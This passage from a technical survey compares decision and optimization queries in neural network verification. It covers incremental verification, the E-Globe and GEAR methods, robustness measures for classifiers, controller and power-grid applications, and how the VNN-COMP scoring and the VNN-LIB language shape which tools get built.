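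The number may be low partly because the conflicts are longer than necessary. The verifier records every phase it had fixed when it reached the contradiction, including phases that did not contribute to it. On the small network at t = 1/2, a search that splits h₂ first might record "h₂ active and h₁ inactive", although "h₁ inactive" alone is enough for a contradiction and would rule out more cases. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening the conflicts to future work because it requires extra analysis.

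The largest gain came on queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When a query timed out, the verifier split its region in half and checked each half separately. Each half was a stricter query, so the verifier could reuse all the conflicts from the original. On 491 queries that needed at least one split, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Yet the verifier recorded only 7.9 conflicts on average and used them 1.7 times. Each use may have removed a large part of the search. But the new program also keeps the encoded network in memory between queries, which could explain some of the gain if the baseline did not do the same.

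The last test was a search for a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a network's classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts, and for those images the average set size fell only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

None of the three tests varied the output threshold, so the savings for a bisection to find M are unknown. The radius test is the closest comparison because its search also moves in both directions and can use conflicts from only one side.

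### Reusing the search tree

Other methods of *incremental verification* reuse the way an earlier search divided the problem rather than its conclusions. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) consider a network whose weights have changed slightly, for instance because an engineer rounded them to save memory. A conflict from the old network might be false for the new one, so their tool, IVAN, starts from the parts that remained at the end of the old search, the *leaves* of its tree, and computes a new bound for each. This is safe for any change of weights because the leaves together cover every combination of phases and IVAN reuses none of the old bounds.

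IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds. In an example by Ugare and colleagues, verifying the changed network from scratch requires computing nine bounds, starting from the old leaves requires five, and starting from the shortened tree requires three. On image classifiers, the geometric mean speedup was 2.4x. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues keep this approach but first examine the old parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. On 1,445 problems, their method helped mainly where a counterexample existed and was about as fast as IVAN where none did.

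Leaves are also useful when the network stays the same and the region grows, a case where conflicts don't carry over. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) look for pixels that can vary without changing a classification. After each successful proof, they let more pixels vary, so the next region contains the last one. On networks with 100 neurons, starting from the previous leaves made the whole procedure more than 1.7 times as fast. For example, the average time per traffic sign fell from 477 to 275 seconds.

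On networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons, reusing leaves made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues suggest that a split that works for one query is unlikely to work for the next because there are so many neurons to choose from. Their program also discards the leaves when there are too many.

Reusing the results of failed attacks saved more time. When a new query lets one more pixel vary, the program starts from the input that came closest to a misclassification in the previous query and changes only the new pixel. The average time for traffic signs fell further, from 275 to 55 seconds, and the time for the largest digit classifier fell from 9,116 to 5,407 seconds. A bisection over thresholds could similarly start each search for a witness from the best input found so far.

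Starting from the leaves of the previous search would work especially well when the threshold falls between queries. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of split counts, that bounds and splits do not depend on the threshold. If the verifier answers "no" at t, every part it split had a bound above t, and therefore above any lower threshold. A new search at a lower threshold would split all these parts again unless it found a witness first. Starting from the leaves avoids this repeated work. If the verifier has also saved the leaves' bounds, it can discard every leaf whose bound is at or below the new threshold and continue splitting the rest.

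A bisection that saved all this work between queries would search a single tree, much as an optimizer does. Part of MarabouOpt's advantage over MarabouBin may therefore come from keeping its work, which a better bisection could also do. The experiments on leaves did not test this, because they changed the weights or the region rather than the threshold.

### Local optimization and a tolerated gap

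An optimizer can also save time by stopping before the gap closes. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast search for good outputs with bound propagation and stops when the best output found and the bound differ by at most ε. *E-Globe* minimizes, so this description reverses its directions.

For the search, they write each unstable neuron with input s and output h as

s = p − q, h = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0.

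The last condition, a *complementarity constraint*, forces p or q to be zero. If q = 0, then h = s and the neuron is active. If p = 0, then h = 0 and s is zero or negative, so the neuron is inactive. The encoding is exact and needs no binary variables, but the product makes the problem nonlinear. A local solver can find a good solution quickly, but it doesn't prove that no better one exists. On the small network, a local solver that starts where the output is flat may return 0, which is a correct lower bound on M but far below 2/3.

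In practice, the solver only requires p·q to be below a threshold between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. Li and colleagues report that this changes the result by less than 10⁻⁵. The result can be checked by running the network on the solver's input.

The local solver came much closer to the optimum than a gradient attack. On 100 problems for an image classifier, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the solver's average distance from the optimum was 0.003, compared with 0.204 for the attack. With changes of up to 0.01, the averages were 0.0005 and 0.17. Li and colleagues also report that the local solver gave a bound in every case, while the attack gave one in 42% and 21% of cases.

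These percentages make the attack look worse than it is. The output at any permitted input is a valid lower bound on M, so an attack that kept its best output would always return a valid bound. Li and colleagues nevertheless say that the attack gives none when it finds no counterexample. Each attack also took only about 0.002 seconds, while the local solver could take up to 30 seconds. A user could run about 5,000 attacks from different inputs in ten seconds, but the paper does not compare the two methods with equal time.

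How the local solver compares with a MILP solver depends on the number of unstable neurons, each of which requires one binary variable in the MILP. With few unstable neurons, the MILP solver can be faster. With more than about 120, it was typically about 100 times slower than the local solver, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. The local solver finished within 30 seconds on problems with up to roughly 180 unstable neurons. But the MILP solver also had to prove that its answer was optimal, so a fairer test would measure how long it takes to find an equally good output. Because of the timeouts, the reference value for some problems may not be a proven optimum.

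The full method adds branch and bound with β-CROWN to prove an upper bound. It calls the local solver only occasionally, because each call takes longer than computing a bound, and it gives priority to splits that agree with the phases of the best solution found. Li and colleagues tested this on one hard problem, which took the MILP solver more than 2,000 seconds. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1. The speedup over the MILP solver grew rapidly with ε, and they summarize it as two to three orders of magnitude. After the first rounds, nearly all the progress came from lowering the upper bound, because the local solver had found an almost optimal output at the start.

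A larger ε thus reduces the work needed for a proof. But a single test problem is too little evidence of a typical speedup. A MILP solver can also stop once its optimality gap is small enough. If its time in this comparison is the time to the exact optimum, part of the speedup comes from E-Globe computing a less precise answer.

### An error in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode for E-Globe updates the bound incorrectly. Converted to maximization, it sets the upper bound on M to the lowest of the previous bound and the bounds of the two new parts. It should use the highest bound among all parts that may still contain the maximum.

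The printed rule can give a wrong answer on the small network. Suppose that t = 1/2 and the local solver has found only the output 0. The bound for the whole region is 5/6, and splitting h₁ gives parts with the bounds 2/3 and 0. The rule takes the lowest of the three bounds, 0, as the new upper bound. This equals the best output found, so the algorithm stops and reports that the output never exceeds 1/2, although it reaches 2/3. An appendix describes the update as based on all remaining parts, which would be correct if no discarded part mattered, so the error may be in the printed rule but not in the program.

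A second problem is that the pseudocode discards every part whose bound is below the fixed threshold, which is right for a decision query but not for finding M. At t = 3/4, both parts of the small network have bounds below the threshold, so the algorithm discards them, which proves the answer is "no". But one of them contains the maximum, and if the best output so far is still 0, the algorithm has not located M to within a small ε. To return a valid interval for M, it must either discard only parts whose bounds do not exceed the best output so far, or include the bounds of discarded parts in the final upper bound.

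### From verification to constrained optimization

In the optimization queries so far, every input in a simple region is permitted, so any output the solver computes can serve as the incumbent. Many other optimization problems also have nonlinear constraints, which can make it hard to find any permitted point. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend bound propagation to such problems in *GEAR* and explain why a verifier's bounds and attacks are not enough by themselves.

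One of their examples, restated for maximization, is to maximize x between 0 and 1 subject to x ≤ 1/2. The answer is 1/2. A verifier that bounds only the objective ignores the constraint, so it gives an upper bound of 1 for every interval that contains x = 1, however small, and more splitting never removes that interval. An attack that ignores the constraint returns x = 1, which is not permitted, so its value would be a false incumbent.

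GEAR adds a multiple of each constraint to the objective before it computes the bound. Here it can use

x + λ(1/2 − x), with λ ≥ 0.

The added term is zero or positive at every permitted point, so the maximum of this expression is still an upper bound on the answer. With λ = 1, the expression equals 1/2 everywhere, which is the exact optimum. For nonlinear constraints, GEAR applies the same method to linear bounds on the constraints, which it computes by bound propagation for thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. It also searches separately for permitted points with good values, because in optimization the threshold for discarding boxes is the best value found so far (the incumbent), which the solver has to find itself.

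Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems with a 180-second limit. GEAR solved 421, and Gurobi, the best of the six other solvers that can prove an optimum, solved 401. GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not. GEAR alone solved 16 problems, all of which had exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. On easy problems, GEAR took between 4 and 29 seconds, while the fastest of the other solvers typically took a few hundredths of a second. GEAR was slower partly because it first has to prepare its calculations for the GPU. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables.

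Zhou and colleagues also started from a standard verifier and added GEAR's components one group at a time.

| Components | Optimal point found | Solved with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation and gradient attack | 56 | 0 |
| + simplification and CPU methods | 396 | 219 |
| + search for permitted points | 471 | 269 |
| + bounds that use the constraints | 472 | 366 |
| + tighter relaxations | 478 | 410 |
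| + new splitting rule (full GEAR) | 478 | 421 |

The zero in the first row makes verifiers look weaker than they are. On the 95 problems without constraints, the attack reached the optimal value 56 times, but the program did not keep these points as incumbents. The optimizer built from α,β-CROWN does keep them. Turning a verifier into an optimizer therefore takes much less change than this row suggests when the task is to find a network's largest output over a box, where every input is permitted.

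The later rows are consistent with E-Globe's single full search. With a search for permitted points, GEAR found an optimal point for 471 problems but proved optimality for only 269. Adding the remaining components let it prove optimality for 152 more problems and find an optimal point for seven more.

The benchmarks are general nonlinear programs from two public collections, not verification problems for ReLU networks, so the comparison with Gurobi does not show which of the two would find a ReLU network's maximum sooner. Gurobi can use the exact MILP encoding for that problem, but GEAR cannot because it does not accept integer variables.

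## Which question applications ask

Published applications use both kinds of query, and the choice usually depends on what the user will do with the answer. Tjeng and colleagues describe two ways to measure an image classifier's robustness to small changes in the input, one requiring a decision query for each image and the other an optimization.

### Two measures for image classifiers

*Adversarial accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change, such as changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. *Mean minimum adversarial distortion* is the average size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Finding that change is the minimum-perturbation problem described earlier.

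The mean smallest harmful change and the share of images robust at a fixed radius can rank networks differently. Suppose the smallest harmful changes for three images are all 0.09 on one network, and 0.02, 0.11 and 0.11 on another. The first network has the higher mean, 0.09 against 0.08, but at a radius of 0.1 it is robust on none of the images, while the second is robust on two. The individual values are more informative than either measure because they give the share of robust images at every radius.

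Tjeng and colleagues report average times of 3.5 to 312 seconds per image for determining adversarial accuracy. The table shows five of their eleven tests. The last column gives the share of images that the network misclassifies under some permitted change, or a range for that share if timeouts left some images undecided.

| Images, radius | ReLU neurons | Unstable neurons, average | Time per image | Share misclassified |
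|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Digits, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Digits, 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| Digits, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| Colour photos, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

Checking the largest network took only 15 seconds per image, probably because it misclassifies 73% of the unmodified images, which settles those queries immediately.

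Tjeng and colleagues show the times for finding the smallest distortions only in a chart, and summarize them as two to three orders of magnitude shorter than Reluplex's. These tests used networks with 40 and 60 hidden neurons and no robust training. No network appears in both sets of tests, so the paper does not show how much longer finding the smallest distortion takes than a yes-or-no check.

The smallest distortions also help explain when attacks fail. At a radius of 0.4, a gradient attack found a misclassification for 39% of the digit images, although one existed for 49%. The attack missed far more often when the smallest harmful distortion was close to the radius.

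### Shrinking attacks to the smallest possible change

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used repeated yes-or-no checks to find the smallest distortions that make a network misclassify an image. They took ten images of handwritten digits and tried to make a network mistake each one for each of the nine other digits, for 90 cases in total. A gradient attack supplied the first misclassified image. Reluplex then tested smaller distances by binary search, to a precision of 0.001.

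They repeated this for an ordinary network and for one trained on attacked images, both with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They also measured distance in two ways, as the largest change to any pixel and as the sum of the changes to all pixels. The distances in the table are averages over the finished cases.

| Network | Distance | Finished | Attack | Smallest | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
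| Ordinary | largest change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | sum of changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Trained on attacks | largest change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained on attacks | sum of changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was close to optimal on average, though in many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. The cases Reluplex finished may not be typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance by the first measure was 0.042 in the finished cases but 0.063 in all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish where a misclassification was nearby.

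Searches that used the sum of changes finished less often. Encoding the sum adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, and the search also starts from a larger distance. For the ordinary network, the average attack distance over all 90 cases was 7.551 for the sum and 0.063 for the other measure. Starting from these averages, a search to a precision of 0.001 takes about 13 queries for the sum and six for the other measure.

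Carlini and colleagues also used the distances to judge the training method. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (They report this as a 423% increase, but the increase is about 323%.) In seven of these cases, the smallest change shrank, by 12.8% on average. Decision queries could have shown how many cases the training protects at one radius, but not how much more an attacker has to change the input.

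### Classifiers in 2026

Both studies are now largely outdated as guides to network size. The classifiers in the 2026 verification competition include networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights for small colour photos, and one with 138 million weights and 150,528 input values. Network size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since some queries for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change.

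Ladner and colleagues describe a test that better shows what is routine. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six robustly trained classifiers, with a fixed radius and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 decision queries, 2,994 timed out.

Even a small share of timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. One classifier was provably robust on 66.0% of the images and the verifier timed out on another 6.6%, so its true share lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version was provably robust on 60.3% with timeouts on 14.3%, so its share lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and either network could be the more robust one.

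Finding an exact radius is still harder. The 2026 experiment on reusing conflicts left most of its digit images unsolved, though it used a different verifier.

### Controllers: bounds, verdicts and best inputs

Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN includes several kinds of control problems. In one kind, *reachability*, the user starts from a system's possible current states and finds a box that contains every possible state one step later. That box becomes the input region for the next step, so the user needs its numerical limits.

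In one example, the state x lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is x plus 0.1 times the output f of a network. For the small network used throughout, the next state also lies between −1 and 1. Adding the separate ranges of x and 0.1·f gives a looser upper limit of about 1.07, so the next step starts from a larger region than necessary.

Proving that a controller is stable leads to a decision query instead. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target. The change in V must therefore be negative, so the threshold is zero and an engineer doesn't need to choose it.

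At the target itself the change is exactly zero, which is a tie. The tutorial's program avoids this by checking that

V(next state) − 0.9·V(current state) < 10⁻⁶.

This proves that V falls wherever V is at least 10⁻⁵, but leaves open what happens closer to the target.

A planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost and then has to carry it out, so the best input matters as much as the optimal value. The best input also matters in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist, 2023), where the optimization chooses a limited number of pixels that maximize a label's score. New networks trained on 100 of the 784 pixels reached up to 93.4% accuracy on handwritten digits. A decision query could return any set of pixels whose score passes the threshold, even one far from the best.

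### Worst-case violations in power grids

Grid operators regularly solve the *optimal power flow* problem, which is to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading a generator or a line. A neural network can predict the solution about 100 times as fast as an ordinary solver, but its prediction may break these limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) compute the largest violation over all demands in a polytope.

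For a generator, they define the violation as

max(predicted output − upper limit, lower limit − predicted output, 0),

and they take the largest value over all generators. They encode the network and these maxima as a MILP and maximize until the optimality gap is zero. The solution gives the size of the worst violation and the demand that causes it. A second MILP does the same for overloaded lines.

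On grids with up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect), the worst case was up to ten times as large as the estimate from sampling. The worst predictions occurred at the edges of the range of demands used in training. Venzke and colleagues therefore trained networks on a wider range of demands than the networks would face in use, which reduced the worst case. They needed the worst-case input to find this remedy and the exact worst-case value to measure its effect.

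One of their shortcuts weakens the guarantee. They fix the phase of every neuron that never changes phase on the training and test data, but its phase could still change elsewhere in the region. If the data for the small network contained only negative inputs, h₁ would seem always inactive. Fixing it as inactive would confine the search to x ≤ 0 and give a maximum of 0 instead of 2/3. A violation found this way is real, but the computed maximum is not a proven upper bound unless the fixed phases are proved separately.

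This work uses a linear approximation of the grid's physics. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) report in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* that a later worst-case calculation with the full nonlinear equations took up to five hours, even for small grids. They adapted linear problems of the earlier kind to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that checks the sign of one output. Because a grid can have thousands of limits, they add layers that compute the smallest margin to any limit, using the pairwise construction that Bunel and colleagues use for "and" and "or". Combining 2ⁿ margins takes 2ⁿ − 1 extra ReLUs, and one query then covers them all.

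Chevalier and colleagues report speedups over Gurobi that can exceed 100 times. The comparison involves a different solver and a GPU, and perhaps also a different question. They describe the verifier as stopping work on a branch once the bound shows that no limit is violated there. That is enough for a yes-or-no verdict but not for the exact worst margin.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses the bounds during training to penalize large worst-case violations. Training needs a numerical bound to detect whether a small change in the weights improved the network. For networks that predict generator power, the bound on voltage violations fell to at most 0.1 of the nominal voltage on every grid, and to 0.0 on one with 118 buses. The bound on violations of the generators' power limits fell by at least 55%. Some of this improvement may come from tighter bounds rather than safer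 networks, because without the penalty, the bounds on generator power were too loose to be practical.

Some researchers object to deciding whether to use a network by its worst case. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that networks whose costs are on average within 1% of the optimum can be orders of magnitude worse in the worst case. It argues that screening networks by worst-case results is computationally demanding and too pessimistic. The objection applies equally to decision queries, because requiring the worst case to meet a threshold based on average performance would rule out most of these networks.

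### What the competition rewards

In the verification competition, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 problems in 2026. Tools earn no bonus for speed. The organisers scale the points for each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives every benchmark equal weight.

Under the scoring rules, a tool can expect to gain points by guessing if it is confident enough. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a "no" that is correct with probability p has an expected score of 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 15/16, or 93.75%. The break-even point is lower in practice, because a wrong "no" usually loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, looks for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and local search, and answers "no" if the range it finds contains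 no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The tool gave 204 of them, and the organisers counted only two of all its answers as incorrect.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, shows how much easier it is to answer "yes" by finding a counterexample than to prove that none exists. It runs a gradient attack and then bound propagation, without splitting the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

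Some of the problems began as questions about a maximum. One benchmark, for networks that predict power flow, is intended to test whether worst-case violations stay within a tolerance. Extra layers compute the violation, and the property compares it with a threshold. The proposers adjusted the threshold and the size of the input changes according to whether a simple gradient attack easily found a violation, so the threshold reflects both the difficulty of the problem and what a grid can withstand. The benchmark for vision transformers similarly leaves out images on which an attack succeeds or a quick bound proves robustness. Such filtering probably favours problems in which the optimum is close to the threshold, where a yes-or-no check saves the least work compared with finding the optimum.

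### What the query language can express

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines verification as deciding whether a property holds and calls VNN-LIB the de facto standard language for queries. Roy and colleagues define a VNN-LIB 2.0 query as a version number, network declarations and a list of assertions.

The language has no way to state an objective, so a user cannot write a query that asks for M. A single query also cannot state that M = 2/3 for the small network, because this requires both that some input gives 2/3 and that no input gives more. The user has to submit these as two queries. To bisect, the user has to write a new query for each threshold.

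Version 2.0 lets a query declare that two networks are identical or have the same structure, so that a solver can share bounds between them. This works within one query, but the language has no equivalent for a series of queries with different thresholds. Roy and colleagues mention derivatives and a format for proof certificates as proposed extensions, but not objectives.

The scoring and the language probably influence what developers build. A tool that proves M ≤ t + 0.001 earns no points if it can't determine whether M exceeds t. A tool that computes M exactly earns the same 10 points as one that returns any witness. This rewards developers for good attacks and for stopping once the threshold question is answered, but not for keeping the best output found or closing the optimality gap. It also encourages engineers to turn their questions into yes-or-no checks, as the proposers of the power-flow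 benchmark did.

The competition's influence has limits, since the winner, α,β-CROWN, also computes bounds and optimizes. Building a verifier has also become much easier. Two people had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. A group that needs an optimizer for its own networks may now be able to build one, rather than wait for competition rewards to encourage others to do so.
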